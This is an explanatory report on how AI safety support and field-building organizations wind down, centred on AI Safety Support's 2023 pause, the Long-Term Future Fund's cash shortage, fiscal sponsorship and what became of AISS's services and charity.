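# How AI safety support and field-building organizations close or hand over their programs

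## What these organizations do, who pays for them and what closing means

AI safety is the effort to keep advanced artificial intelligence from causing serious harm, through technical research and policy. Support organizations serve the field's people and projects by training newcomers, giving career advice, running offices and events, and making small grants, but do little or no research themselves. Bringing people into AI safety and helping them contribute is usually called field-building. Between 2023 and 2026, several support organizations, including an advice service, a shared office, a fellowship for students and a grantmaking fund, stopped because the people who ran them decided to stop, without scandal or insolvency proceedings. How a program closes depends a good deal on who paid for it and which legal entity held its money.

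### What they offer, and why users rarely pay

BlueDot Impact runs introductory courses. MATS pairs promising researchers with experienced mentors for twelve weeks in Berkeley, California. AI Safety Camp runs a looser, cheaper program in which part-time teams work online for three months. The London Initiative for Safe AI provides desks. A converted hotel in Blackpool, England, offers free or subsidized room and board to people who work on catastrophic risks or want to start. AI Safety Support (AISS), which paused in 2023, helped people enter the field.

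Few of these services could survive on what their users would pay. Students, people between jobs and independent researchers have little money to spare, and some programs pay their participants, as the ERA fellowship in Cambridge does for eight weeks each summer. The services also aim to lower the chance of catastrophe, which would benefit everybody, so no single user has much reason to cover the cost.

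A business learns from its customers whether to continue, but a free service learns this mostly from a grantmaker, perhaps once a year. The grantmaker has its own theory of what the field needs, so having grateful users doesn't guarantee that a service will be funded.

### The grantmakers

The largest funder is Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. Its money comes mainly from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. When it changed its name, it reported having directed more than $4 billion across all causes since 2014 (Coefficient Giving, 2025). The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a digest by Manifund, a platform that raises money for new charities, lists 232 grants totaling about $409 million for AI safety and neighboring risks in 2025.

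The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), by contrast, made grants to individuals and small projects. When it started in 2017, few others funded AI safety, according to EA Funds' *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*, the post that announced its end in August 2026.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) organizes grant rounds for Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. Each evaluator states how much good an additional dollar would do at each applicant, and Tallinn states how far he wants to defer to each evaluator. Software then calculates the grant amounts from both sets of numbers. SFF's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) put that year's total at $34.33 million, against an advance estimate of $10 to $20 million. Applicants can hardly plan around a budget that uncertain, even when it turns out larger than estimated.

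The FTX Future Fund was a philanthropic arm of FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange that Sam Bankman-Fried founded. FTX collapsed in November 2022. On 10 November, the fund's whole team resigned in an open letter, warning that the fund would probably be unable to honor many grants it had already committed. Fortune's *Team behind Sam Bankman-Fried charity FTX Future Fund have quit* (2022) reported the letter the next day. Months later, The Deep Dive's *Future Fund Beneficiaries Still Scrambling Months After FTX Collapse* described some grantees who had no money at all and others who feared that FTX's new management, which was recovering funds for creditors, would force them to pay back the money they had.

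That left support organizations dependent on a few funders. Open Philanthropy accounts for about 72 percent of the total in the 2025 column of Manifund's bulletin, though Manifund warns that some dollars appear in two rows. Manifund's forecasts for 2026 lower that share to roughly 54 percent because several new funders have arrived. But some of these funders draw on the same money. Moskovitz, Open Philanthropy's main funder, joined Tallinn as a second funder of SFF's main round in 2026 and provided $29.03 million of the $63.13 million it recommended. A support organization turned down by Open Philanthropy has lost most of its possible income, and the next funder it approaches may also depend partly on Moskovitz's money.

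### The arithmetic of runway

Runway is how long an organization can keep operating on the money it has, calculated as cash divided by monthly spending. For example, a hypothetical training program with $300,000 in the bank on 1 January and costs of $50,000 a month has six months of runway, so its money lasts until 30 June. Its only likely funder needs four months to decide on a grant.

If the director applies on 1 January, the answer comes at the end of April with $100,000 left. If she waits until 1 March, the answer comes at the end of June with nothing left. At first sight, then, she has two months to make up her mind. But a refusal on 30 June would leave her unable to finish a course that is under way or pay her staff through their notice. Suppose an orderly ending takes two months at full cost. Then:

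latest time to apply = runway − decision time − closing time = 6 − 4 − 2 = 0 months from now

So a director with six months of cash left has to apply now and be ready to start closing the day a refusal arrives. She can't try one funder after another, because a second four-month wait would end two months after the money runs out. Cutting costs to $40,000 a month would make the cash last seven and a half months, six weeks longer.

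Real decision times can be shorter or longer than the invented one. According to Manifund, Coefficient Giving promises an answer to field-building proposals within three months, which would leave the director a month to spare. SFF closed applications for its main 2026 round on 22 April and published the results on 30 September, more than five months later. That would be too late for her unless she won one of the faster "speculation grants" that SFF makes between rounds.

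Funders may also announce grants before paying them. When the Survival and Flourishing Fund announced its 2025 results, $18.42 million of the total had not yet been distributed. Another $8.83 million was in matching pledges, which are paid only if the recipient finds other donors first.

### The project and the charity around it

An AI safety program that closes is often a project without a legal entity of its own. Many such programs have a name, a website and a few staff, while a registered charity holds their money under an arrangement called fiscal sponsorship. Northeastern University School of Law's *Nonprofit QA Resource Fiscal Sponsorships* (2025) describes the usual American form, in which a charity with 501(c)(3) status, the tax code's category for charitable bodies, accepts and manages funds for the project, which operates under the charity's tax exemption. A written agreement sets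 out who is responsible for what.

Fiscal sponsorship appeals to small teams because it is fast. Ashgro, a sponsor that specializes in AI safety, argues that founding a charity is often not worth the expense for a small or short-lived project. It charges 5 to 10 percent of a project's revenue. In *Fiscal sponsorships for AI safety research*, Convergence Analysis, a nonprofit that also does its own research, offers sponsorship for about 7 percent of a project's spending and asks for a budget of at least $100,000 a year. Convergence receives and holds the grants, pays the team, files the tax returns and keeps the books, while the project does the research, recruits its people and raises the money. Sponsorship fees are among the few fees that organizations in the field charge, and they too come out of grants.

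SFF's 2025 list shows which charity receives each payment, and it is often not the applicant. Money for AI Safety Camp goes to Ashgro, while money for AI Lab Watch, a site that rates the safety practices of AI companies, goes to Lightcone Infrastructure, the nonprofit that runs the forum LessWrong.

How a program closes depends largely on which kind of sponsorship it had. Nonprofit Quarterly describes two common models. Under comprehensive sponsorship, the project's assets, liabilities and activities belong to the sponsor. The project can close without any legal entity dissolving, and the sponsor keeps the leftover money and unpaid bills. Under a pre-approved grant relationship, a separate entity runs the project and the sponsor only funds it, so that entity has to settle its own debts and, if it is closing too, dissolve. A shared name can make a project and its host hard to tell apart. AISS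 was a project inside an Australian charity called AI Safety Support Ltd, and either could stop without the other.

The founders can't keep the money, whoever holds it. American law requires a 501(c)(3) organization to dedicate its assets permanently to exempt purposes. According to *Organizational test*, a page by the IRS (the US tax authority), if the organization dissolves, its assets must continue to serve an exempt purpose or go to government, and a state or local government that receives them must use them for the public. Australia's regulator, the Australian Charities and Not-for-profits Commission, notes that many charities' governing documents contain a winding-up clause that requires the charity to give whatever remains after paying its debts to another charity with similar purposes. The people in charge may still have a real choice about which charity receives it, though the governing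 document can prescribe how they choose, and the members generally have to agree.

### Pause, closure, handover, spend-down

People use the same vague phrases to announce quite different events when a program stops. A closure ends the program permanently, while a pause stops the service but keeps the name, the website and perhaps the charity, so that somebody could restart it. A pause can't always last indefinitely, since the ACNC mentions a year without operating as one ground on which a court may wind up a charity.

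In a handover, another organization takes over the running program or the job the program did. The difference matters to users, because a successor might keep the staff and curriculum or might only promise to serve the same kind of people in its own way. In a spend-down, a fund gives away its remaining balance before it closes, as the LTFF set out to do with about $3.7 million. One organization can go through several of these, for instance by pausing one service, handing over another and dissolving its charity a year later.

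A wind-down is an orderly end chosen by the people in charge. In a forced closure, somebody else decides, such as a court or a creditor, or events leave no choice, as at the FTX Future Fund. In Australia, the distinction depends on solvency, the ability to pay debts when they fall due. A solvent charity may wind itself up voluntarily but must stay solvent throughout. If it is insolvent, it should consider handing its affairs to an administrator or liquidator, and a creditor may ask a court to close it.

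The law distinguishes clearly between voluntary closure and insolvency, but the distinction is blurry in practice. The ACNC lists being unable to get funding among its examples of reasons for a *voluntary* winding up. If the board of the invented training program votes to close on 1 May, after a funder has refused it and with $100,000 in the bank, the decision is voluntary. If the same board holds out for unlikely funding until July and then can't pay wages, the charity is insolvent. The funder gave the same answer in both cases, and only the date of the vote differed. So "closed by decision" covers both founders who could have raised more money but didn't want to and founders who could choose little more than the date.

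### Exit grants

A funder can soften this with an exit grant, a last grant that gives an organization time to look for other money or close properly. Open Philanthropy has used the term for years. In 2016 it gave Future of Research, a group that wanted to improve how science works, $300,000 over two years, and it later gave a final $150,000, which is one more year at the same rate. An exit grant doesn't necessarily mean that the funder thinks the grantee is bad. In this case the reason lay mostly with Open Philanthropy, which said it had focused less on science policy than it expected and didn't feel able to evaluate the group's work properly.

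The best-known case in AI safety dates from October 2023, when Open Philanthropy recommended $1,866,559 for the Center for AI Safety, which does research, field-building and advocacy. Open Philanthropy described the sum as an exit grant that would cover approximately one year of operations, which works out at about $155,000 a month. In the runway formula, twelve months of cash minus four for a decision and two for closing leaves six months to find a new funder and write the application, compared with none for the invented director.

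The Center did not close. In 2025 the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) recommended $289,000 for it, after already awarding it a speculation grant of $433,911. Even the larger figure would pay for less than three months at the 2023 rate, so the Center either found other donors or cut its spending substantially. In 2026 it was still well enough established that SFF's organizers consulted it on other people's grants, according to Manifund. The Center is a single, unusually prominent case, so its survival is weak evidence of how a small advice service would fare with the same twelve months.

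### The graveyard

The closest thing to a public record of AI safety projects that have ended is the "graveyard" on a map published by AISafety.com, a hub of resources for the field. The map shows organizations, programs and projects in AI safety, with a searchable list of the same entries underneath. The first version appeared in 2023. *Map of AI Safety v2*, the announcement of its successor, describes 16 categories and the graveyard, which the makers included because they thought people would find it useful to see discontinued projects. The announcement doesn't include a count of those projects. In March 2026 the map had a little over 300 entries outside the graveyard, about 40 of them mainly in training and education and about 25 mainly in research support.

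The graveyard is almost certainly missing many closed programs. Its makers invite users to suggest additions and removals, but people who have just closed a program have other priorities, such as finding a job. The hub runs on about $100,000 a year from SFF, which covers one full-time and one part-time salary, and volunteers do the rest. Official registers don't fill the gap. The ACNC keeps former charities on its public register and marks them as no longer registered, but a project run inside a sponsor never had its own entry.

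Some organizations only partly close. In March 2026, AISS was still listed as active, as the host of a long list of links, and so were a few blogs that no longer published new posts. That's defensible, since people still read the links and archives, but a count of closed organizations would miss them. The closures that outsiders can study in detail are mostly those whose founders wrote an explanation. Founders with the time and goodwill to do that probably closed their organizations in a more orderly way than those who let the website lapse.

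## Why AI Safety Support stopped in 2023

JJ Hepburn, who ran AISS, briefly explained in July 2023 why it had stopped and warned readers that their questions might go unanswered, but then answered several. According to those answers, the service was well liked but ran out of money while waiting for a decision from the LTFF, which was itself nearly out of money and hadn't told its applicants.

### What AISS did

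Hepburn and Linda Linsefors, who had both organized events such as AI Safety Camp, started AISS in May 2020. They thought many people wanted to work on AI safety but had no colleagues or institution to support them. By October, AISS was an incorporated association in Australia. In November, Linsefors introduced it on the Effective Altruism Forum, a site for a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good. Many of the field's donors and workers belong to that movement.

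Newcomers could book a call with either founder to discuss what to do next. Twice a month, AISS held an online discussion day, with one session timed for the Americas and another for Asia and the Pacific. A speaker gave a talk, usually on research too unfinished for a paper, and then participants split into small groups. AISS also tried out a mentorship scheme. Anyone could ask for a mentor, and mentors had to be either at least in the third year of a PhD or independent researchers with a few publications.

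AISS then added more services. It helped grow the AI Alignment Slack, a chat workspace that Andrei Alexandru had created, where people looked for study partners and compared notes on graduate school applications. It sent a newsletter and acted as fiscal sponsor for other people's projects. In December 2021 it began offering free health coaching to anyone working on AI safety. Its best-known page was probably a long directory of the field's communities, newsletters, blogs and discussion groups, which Linsefors was still updating in December 2024 (*Lots of Links*). Hepburn announced a new website about AI safety training in January 2023, half a year before AISS closed.

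One user who thanked Hepburn after the closure had used the sponsorship, the coaching, the newsletter and the Slack, and suspected they had used other AISS services without realizing it. This suggests a fundraising problem, because a grantmaker can't easily count users who don't know whose service they are using. Another commenter thought AISS mattered most to people without friends in the field's inner circles, who are also the people a grantmaker is least likely to hear from.

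### Its recorded funding

Funding was uncertain from the start. In 2020 a Canadian donor and an American donor pledged money on condition that they could deduct it from their taxes, which an Australian association couldn't offer them without a sponsor. The founders put a planned survey of career obstacles on hold until they had enough money for a year. When Linsefors introduced AISS that November, a fairly large donation the founders were counting on had just been delayed, and they didn't know when it would arrive.

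AI Safety Support (AISS) later received larger grants. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry, *AI Safety Support (Organisation)*, lists a total of $425,000 by July 2022: $200,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, $200,000 from the FTX Future Fund and $25,000 from EA Funds, through a Long-Term Future Fund grant in July 2021. If the $425,000 was most of its income, AISS had less than $18,000 a month for the two years before it closed. But the list stops a year before the closure and may be incomplete.

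It's unclear whether the Future Fund paid its $200,000 grant in full. The entry lists AISS as having "received" the money, but the footnote cites the Future Fund's own list of grants, which is evidence that the grant was awarded, not that it was paid. According to the entry's edit history, editors added the figure in the summer of 2022, some months before FTX collapsed, and they don't seem to have revisited it. Hepburn blamed the LTFF for the shortage and didn't mention FTX. One might expect Hepburn to have mentioned it if a large part of the grant had never arrived, so my best guess is that most of the money came, though this is weak evidence.

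### What Hepburn announced

On 30 July 2023, Hepburn published a post titled "Shutting down AI Safety Support", but described the closure in it as an "indefinite pause". AISS had already been inactive for a while and might reopen in some form, possibly with somebody else in charge. Lack of funding was only part of the reason, and Hepburn wasn't looking for offers of money. The charity around the project, AI Safety Support Ltd, would continue to support its other projects.

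When readers asked about the other reasons, Hepburn confirmed both burnout and a lack of funds. Even with full funding, Hepburn would not have wanted to be running AISS the next time it needed money. One commenter said that, as far as they knew, lack of funding was the only reason, and added that restarting is hard because people who aren't paid tend to quit and move on.

These accounts are compatible. The shortage of money stopped the service, and by then Hepburn was too worn out to restart it. The two causes were probably connected, because Hepburn particularly dreaded the next round of fundraising. A few days after the announcement, Hepburn commented on an EA Funds post that dealing with EA Funds was a significant part of the decision to shut down.

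No record shows that Hepburn thought other groups had filled AISS's niche. One commenter welcomed AI Safety Quest, a volunteer group, as a grassroots version of several of AISS's main duties, but also thought the need was growing as more people heard about AI risk. Hepburn's remark that someone else might reopen AISS also counts against the idea that it was no longer needed.

### The LTFF's own shortage

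AISS ran out of cash while Hepburn was still waiting for the LTFF to decide on an application. Hepburn didn't learn until a few days after announcing the closure that the decision was delayed because the LTFF was short of money. A few weeks before that, Hepburn had talked to an individual donor who could have funded AISS for a whole year. The donor hesitated mainly because the LTFF still hadn't decided. The donor assumed that the LTFF had plenty of money and so must have some concern about AISS that outsiders didn't know about.

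*Long Term Future Fund April 2023 grant recommendations* (Bergal, Zhang, Habryka and colleagues, 2023) reported that the fund had $992,870.53 in reserve on 3 July. It had been spending about $1 million a month that spring, so it had roughly one month of runway, less than many of its applicants had. Its managers had put on hold roughly the bottom 40 percent of the grants they considered good enough to fund.

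Three days after Hepburn's announcement, Caleb Parikh (2023), in *EA Funds organisational update*, set out the gap. The LTFF could find good uses for $1 million a month. Parikh, who led EA Funds, expected about $120,000 a month from the public, to which Open Philanthropy would add two dollars for each dollar given:

monthly shortfall = $1,000,000 − ($120,000 + $240,000) = $640,000

So the fund expected to be able to pay for a little over a third of what it wanted to support.

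Donations fell after the FTX collapse and a bad year for technology shares and cryptocurrencies, while applications rose from 35 a month in late 2021 to 90 a month in early 2023. Open Philanthropy, which had supplied about 45 percent of the LTFF's money in 2022, was replacing its fixed grants with the temporary match, because both sides wanted the fund to be more independent. Open Philanthropy had also become a less dependable alternative. According to *We’re no longer “pausing most new longtermist funding commitments”*, it had held back most new grants in AI safety and related areas after November 2022 while it worked out what the loss of FTX's money meant.

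The managers responded by raising the funding bar. *What Does a Marginal Grant at LTFF Look Like?* (Linch Zhang and Parikh, 2023) describes how one manager investigates each application and scores it from −5 to +5, others may add their scores, and the fund approves the grant if the average is above a threshold. That threshold was 2.0 until November 2022, then 2.5, and 2.9 by the summer of 2023, so the fund could reject an application whose score would have been high enough earlier.

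The worst of the shortage was brief. At the end of August, Zhang and Parikh (2023) asked the public for money in *LTFF and EAIF are unusually funding-constrained right now*. By 13 September, six and a half weeks after Hepburn's announcement, the LTFF had raised about $1.1 million, or $3.3 million with Open Philanthropy's match. Zhang no longer considered the fund very short of money for the next six months, although it could still spend only about $550,000 a month. A small bridging grant might have kept AISS running until then, if Hepburn had still wanted to continue.

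### Why decisions took so long

In *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund* (2023), written on stepping down as the fund's chair, Asya Bergal described causes of delay other than lack of money. The fund handled 211 applications in 2020 and 878 in the year to March 2023. Its managers mostly had other jobs and worked on it for three to ten hours a week, and EA Funds had one full-time employee. Bergal had replaced three fixed rounds a year with applications at any time, which brought in proposals that other funders never saw but gave the managers a separate deadline to track for every applicant. After FTX collapsed, more people applied, each decision mattered more, and at least one manager was overwhelmingly busy with the aftermath. Many decisions also had to go through Bergal, who accepted a fair share of the blame for the delays.

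From January 2022 to April 2023, the median applicant waited 29 days. The mean wait over the fund's whole history was 54 days, which implies that a minority waited much longer. These figures presumably leave out people who were still waiting, as Hepburn was.

AISS's application may also have been hard to evaluate for managers with so little time. Rebecca Kagan, a former manager of the fund, commented under Bergal's post that new organizations with substantial budgets took especially long to evaluate, so supporting individuals was easier. AISS wasn't new by 2023, but a group with half a dozen services is still harder to evaluate than a student's request for a stipend.

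The LTFF wasn't obviously slow compared with other funders. One experienced fundraiser guessed that ordinary foundations take three to six months. But the LTFF still promised on its website to answer within eight weeks, and typically in four. An applicant with four months of cash who trusted that promise would expect to have two months left to close in an orderly way if refused. If the answer took four months, the money would be gone by the time it came.

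At least one other person was in Hepburn's position. They had applied at the end of April 2023, and commented under the LTFF's grant report that they had emailed twice over four months without getting a reply. A fund manager apologized, and an explanation was apparently sent right away.

### How a donor misreads silence

Zhang (2023), in *Select examples of adverse selection in longtermist grantmaking*, warned that other grantmakers sometimes have a reason for not funding a fairly well-known project. A donor who can't investigate a project thoroughly may sensibly treat a specialist's hesitation as a warning, but the donor who held back here was mistaken about the specialist.

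An invented example shows how much this can matter. Suppose a donor looks at 100 projects like AISS and thinks that 70 are good and 30 doubtful. A well-funded grantmaker approves good projects quickly and hesitates over doubtful ones, so after two months it has left 10 percent of the good projects and 50 percent of the doubtful ones without an answer. That makes 7 good and 15 doubtful projects. The chance that a project still waiting is good is therefore:

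7 ÷ (7 + 15) ≈ 32%

Now suppose the donor knows that the grantmaker has run short of money. It still turns down half of the doubtful projects on time, but it has to keep 80 percent of the good ones waiting. Then 56 good and 15 doubtful projects are without an answer, and the chance becomes:

56 ÷ (56 + 15) ≈ 79%

The same silence now makes the donor slightly more confident, whereas before it cut their confidence by more than half. After learning about the shortage, Hepburn reasoned similarly that if AISS had been below the LTFF's normal bar, the fund would already have rejected it.

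| What the donor believes about the grantmaker | Good projects left waiting | Doubtful projects left waiting | Chance that a waiting project is good |
|---|---|---|---|
| It has plenty of money | 10% | 50% | 32% |
| It is equally slow with everybody | 50% | 50% | 70% |
| It is short of money | 80% | 50% | 79% |
| It is as likely to be short of money as not | 45% | 50% | 68% |

In the last row, a donor who thinks a shortage is as likely as not ends up almost where they started. So a public hint from the LTFF that money was tight might have undone most of the damage, even if it hadn't published its accounts or vouched for AISS.

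The LTFF had put the bottom 40 percent of its fundable grants on hold, so a long wait may have meant that AISS was fundable but in that group. It may also have meant that a manager had not yet reached the application because of the backlog. Hepburn's inference that AISS had cleared the normal bar is plausible, but the fund doesn't seem to have published a score.

### Faster decisions or better communication

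Hepburn had waited for a decision until the money was gone. Hepburn argued that improving communication would be much easier than speeding up decisions, and would help applicants a great deal however long the decisions took.

In July 2023 the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) had a month of reserves, so a quick decision on a borderline application would probably have been a rejection. That would have let AISS plan its closure, but a rejection without an explanation would have confirmed the donor's suspicion. A two-line email explaining that the LTFF was short of money would have taken a manager a few minutes to write, and Hepburn could have forwarded it to the donor. The donor had assumed that the LTFF didn't need donations, so the email might even have prompted one.

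The case is weaker for the spring. Between March and May the LTFF was still spending about $1 million a month, and its threshold was 2.5 rather than 2.9. If AISS had applied by then and the LTFF had decided promptly, it might have approved the application. Hepburn didn't give the application date, so it's hard to say which of the two would have helped more.

Hepburn's is the only account of the donor's thinking, and the donor may have had reasons for hesitating beyond the main one given. If the donor had paid, AISS would have had a year, but Hepburn would still have wanted to leave before the next fundraising round. The money would have given AISS much more time to find a successor than it had, but might not have saved the service.

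In other comments, Hepburn suggested a more thorough remedy, which was to start a new fund that would have fixed rounds and accept that it couldn't help everyone. Applying to the LTFF was unpleasant largely because of uncertainty, which Hepburn attributed to one fund trying to serve both people who needed money within days and people whose projects needed long investigation. The LTFF's presence also discouraged others from starting a fund for either group. A contributor to the thread at *Uncommon career advice* added that rounds might bring in more money, because applicants who learn they were turned down due to a shortage may start fundraising for the fund.

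Grant rounds would have removed the ambiguity that deterred AISS's donor, because all applicants get an answer at the same time and nobody reads anything into the wait. But rounds don't necessarily shorten the wait. An organization with four months of cash would also have run out during the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main 2026 round, though with an announced date it could have foreseen the gap.

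## What became of AI Safety Support's services, charity and founder

After AISS paused in July 2023, its chat workspace and links page stayed online, and other groups offered similar career calls. The newsletter and health coaching seem to have ended. AISS's Australian charity continued operating, mostly paying stipends for another program. Hepburn went on to run an American fiscal sponsor that took in $4.2 million in 2024.

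### Which services survived

The AI Alignment Slack needed the least work. Hepburn told users it didn't need to shut down because moderating it wasn't much of a burden, but thought the moderation could be better and wanted someone else to take it over. In March 2026 it was still the field's biggest real-time online community, with channels for general topics, specialist subjects and local groups. It's unclear who moderates it now, or whether anyone formally took it over.

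Linsefors, the original maintainer of Lots of Links, still maintains it, but she describes the maintenance as sporadic and asks readers to help. The page still recommends Arkose, a career coaching service that closed in 2025. Newcomers, who are the most likely to need such a list, can't easily tell which other entries are out of date. AISafety.com now provides much of the same information in separate directories of courses, jobs, events and funders.

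The main substitute for AISS's career calls is AI Safety Quest, a volunteer organization that points people to the resources and communities most relevant to them. It was already operating when AISS paused, and Linsefors tells readers who feel overwhelmed to contact it. AISafety.com also has a directory of advisors who offer free calls. These calls probably match a caller's interests better than a call with whichever AISS founder was available, but the caller has to choose an advisor first.

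AISS also compiled a database of training programs, conferences and other events, according to *List of AI safety newsletters and other resources*. AISafety.com now has a calendar of events and training, and a weekly newsletter announces new ones. The calendar may have grown out of the AISS database or replaced it.

In December 2024, Linsefors recommended only newsletters from other organizations, such as the Center for AI Safety, which suggests that AISS no longer sent its own. Health coaching has only partial substitutes, such as Rethink Wellbeing's mental health programs for people who want to do good, whatever cause they work on.

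| AISS service | What happened to it | Who does similar work |
|---|---|---|
| AI Alignment Slack | Still running in March 2026 | No close equivalent of its size |
| Lots of Links | Online, with a latest update from December 2024 | AISafety.com's directories |
| Training database | Unclear | AISafety.com's calendar |
| Career calls | Ended | AI Safety Quest, AISafety.com's advisors |
| Newsletter | Apparently ended | Several other newsletters |
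| Health coaching | Apparently ended | Rethink Wellbeing, in part |
| Fiscal sponsorship | The charity kept its existing projects | Ashgro, Convergence Analysis |

Little of this was a handover. Linsefors's referral to AI Safety Quest comes closest, but there's no sign that AISS gave the volunteers any money, staff or records. The other substitutes look as if they would have existed anyway.

The advisor directory helps people who need advice in 2026, but for judging whether a closure did harm, it isn't evidence that someone halfway through coaching in the summer of 2023 could find help elsewhere.

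### The charity that stayed open

MATS, the research training program in Berkeley, was the largest on record of the other projects that AI Safety Support Ltd continued to support. Before the pause, Open Philanthropy recommended $1,538,000 to the charity for MATS's third cohort, and it added $1,240,840 for the fourth.

The charity was still awarded grants for MATS after AISS paused. In November 2023, Open Philanthropy recommended $732,631 for the Winter 2023-24 program. Its *AI Safety Support — MATS Program 6.0 + 7.0* (2024) announced two more grants totaling $2,381,609. Good Ventures, Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, recorded a further $709,567 in October 2024 in *AI Safety Support — MATS Program Extension* (2024). Altogether, these awards came to about $3.8 million in the fifteen months after the pause, roughly nine times the $425,000 on record for AISS itself. The grant pages name the recipient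 only as "AI Safety Support", so a reader who didn't know about the pause would think the organization was thriving.

Most of this money was probably for stipends. MATS's *Frequently Asked Questions* for the winter 2026 program says that MATS can't provide funding, but that AI Safety Support has offered $14,400 to each scholar who completes the program. It says scholars should treat the money as a private grant for tax purposes. *Apply to MATS 7.0* and *Apply to MATS 8.0*, the calls for the two 2025 cohorts, offered $12,000 from the same source. The weekly rate stayed at $1,200 because the program had grown from ten weeks to twelve. At $12,000 each, the $2,381,609 would cover 198 stipends over two cohorts.

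MATS doesn't explain why an Australian charity pays people to do research in California, but visas may be part of the reason. Scholars from abroad can come on B-1 business visitor visas, which generally don't allow a salary from an American source.

MATS was never solely an AISS project. According to MATS's *Financial Transparency*, the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), a nonprofit that supports university researchers, was its fiscal sponsor until 2024, when MATS began operating as an independent charity. BERI sent the new charity $1,000 on 29 January 2024, presumably to test the transfer, and $499,000 four days later. It had sent another $1 million by early June. Open Philanthropy then divided its support for the sixth and seventh cohorts between the two charities. Good Ventures' *MATS Research — MATS Program 6.0 + 7.0* (2024) records $3,382,029 for MATS's own charity and the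 $2,381,609 for the Australian one. MATS's own charity now held its operating money, while the stipends stayed with the Australian charity.

The charity's accounts help to explain how AISS could run out of money inside an organization that was handling millions. CivicGraph's *AI Safety Support Ltd*, which reproduces data from the Australian charity register, gives these figures, presumably in Australian dollars:

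| Financial year | Revenue | Expenses | Assets at year end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | $154,000 | $154,000 | $350,000 |
| 2022 | $3.0 million | $3.0 million | $1.3 million |
| 2023 | $5.7 million | $5.6 million | $1.2 million |

In the 2023 financial year, the charity gave away $4.7 million, nearly all of it overseas, according to CivicGraph (2026). It ended the year with assets of $1.2 million, but it owed or had already promised almost all of that. Its net assets were $27,000 (about US$18,000), or roughly one month of AISS's recorded funding. Hepburn couldn't have used money that a funder had given for MATS scholars to keep the advice service going.

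A sponsorship fee, which other organizations charge for this kind of work, could have helped. At 5 percent, the bottom of the range that Ashgro now charges, a fee on $5.7 million would be $285,000, or more than ten months of AISS's recorded funding. It isn't clear what the Australian charity charged, if anything, and some of the fee would have gone toward handling the grants. A funder might also have objected to a fee on stipends, which take less work to administer than a whole project.

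In June 2026, CivicGraph still described AI Safety Support Ltd as a registered charity but had no accounts for it later than 2023. The charity's known work by then was paying MATS stipends. *Apply to MATS Summer 2026* lists a stipend of $15,000 for twelve weeks, but it's unclear whether the Australian charity pays that too.

### Hepburn and Ashgro

Hepburn already had another organization, Ashgro, by the time AISS paused. It dates from 2022, according to Siviq, a website that reproduces American charities' tax returns. One of the mission statements Siviq gives for Ashgro is to support anyone who wants to contribute to AI safety, especially new and aspiring researchers, which sounds much more like AISS than like a fiscal sponsor. Hepburn may have first set Ashgro up as an American counterpart to AISS and then narrowed it to the one service that could pay for itself.

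Ashgro offers comprehensive sponsorship, and the leader of each client project becomes an Ashgro employee. Ashgro's *FAQs* list accounting, legal work, tax compliance and an online portal where project leaders can check their remaining funds. The staff also review expenses, work out how to withhold tax from prizes and find out why a grant payment hasn't arrived. The fee depends on a project's size, its number of employees and how complicated its purposes are. Because Ashgro must follow the rules for American charities, it can't support candidates for office and can do only limited lobbying.

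Its main advantage is access to funders that give only to public charities. Grantable's *Ashgro Inc*, a profile compiled from tax filings, lists $2.9 million in grants to Ashgro in 2023 and 2024. The largest source was the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, which passes on money for donors such as the Survival and Flourishing Fund. A donor like that could recommend a grant to an independent researcher who had no way to receive the money without a charity.

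Ashgro received $75,000 in contributions in 2022. Its total revenue was $2,104,518 in 2023 and $4,240,415 in 2024, and its spending rose from $527,410 to $2,672,983 between those two years. Its largest client by program spending in 2024 was Apart Research, at $520,593, followed by Timaeus, which studies how training shapes the behavior of AI models, at $500,354, and Orthogonal, a theoretical research group, at $339,757. Those three accounted for 59 percent of Ashgro's program spending that year. AI Safety Camp has also been a client.

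Hepburn's new charity did the paperwork for Alignment Ecosystem Development, one of its smaller clients, which builds and maintains AISafety.com. Hepburn no longer gave career advice to newcomers, but the website helps them find an advisor.

Ashgro's finances are sturdier than those of AISS, although its headline figures overstate how much money it can use freely. At the end of 2024 it had $3,205,085 in net assets, of which donors had restricted $2,908,662 to particular purposes. That left $296,423. Its management and general costs for the year were $351,838, or about $29,300 a month, so its own runway was:

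$296,423 ÷ $29,300 ≈ 10 months

Ashgro also collects its fees without running a separate appeal. In 2024, a fee of 5 to 10 percent on its $4.19 million in contributions would have brought in between $209,000 and $419,000, and its management costs fell within that range. It reported no fundraising expenses. Its clients do most of the fundraising, which was the part of running AISS that Hepburn had dreaded.

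Ashgro still depends on grantmakers, because a client that loses its grant stops paying fees. But each client applies for grants separately, so Ashgro, unlike AISS, can survive some refusals.

Charity Navigator now lists Ashgro's tax number under the name Sangro Inc, though the mission statement there still refers to Ashgro. The reason for the difference is unclear.

The Australian charity reported the equivalent of 2.3 full-time employees and ten volunteers across all its projects in 2023. Apart from Hepburn's move to Ashgro and Linsefors's work on the links page, there doesn't seem to be a public account of where the staff went.

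### What newcomers lost

CivicGraph describes AISS's approach as "helping instead of vetting". People didn't have to prove they deserved help. MATS, by contrast, selects its scholars, and Ashgro is useful mainly to people who already have a grant or expect one. AI Safety Quest, the Slack and the advisor directory still help people who have neither a place at MATS nor a grant, so the most basic part of AISS's work has survived.

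These people did lose a single place to return to. Somebody might first have called AISS to ask whether to apply for a PhD, then found a study partner on its Slack, and a year later asked AISS to hold a first grant. That person would now have to find three organizations, and without friends in the field may not know that some organizations hold grants for other people. The number of people affected is hard to estimate because there seems to be no public count of how many AISS helped.

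One commenter had discussed with AISS whether it might sponsor British work visas within a year or two, and thought losing that option might affect their decision to move to the UK. Hepburn replied that there were still plans to set up a research organization in the UK. Ashgro spent about $1 million in Europe in 2024, so it can pay people who already live there. But a British work visa generally requires an employer licensed by the British government, and Ashgro doesn't list visas among its services.

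## Arkose closed for lack of funders while AI Safety Camp and Apart Research appealed for money

AISS ran out of money while waiting for one funder to decide. Arkose, a nonprofit that introduced established machine learning researchers to AI safety, applied to every major funder of field-building and closed in 2025 because it lacked the money to continue. AI Safety Camp and Apart Research nearly closed too, but they appealed to the public and survived on much less money than they wanted.

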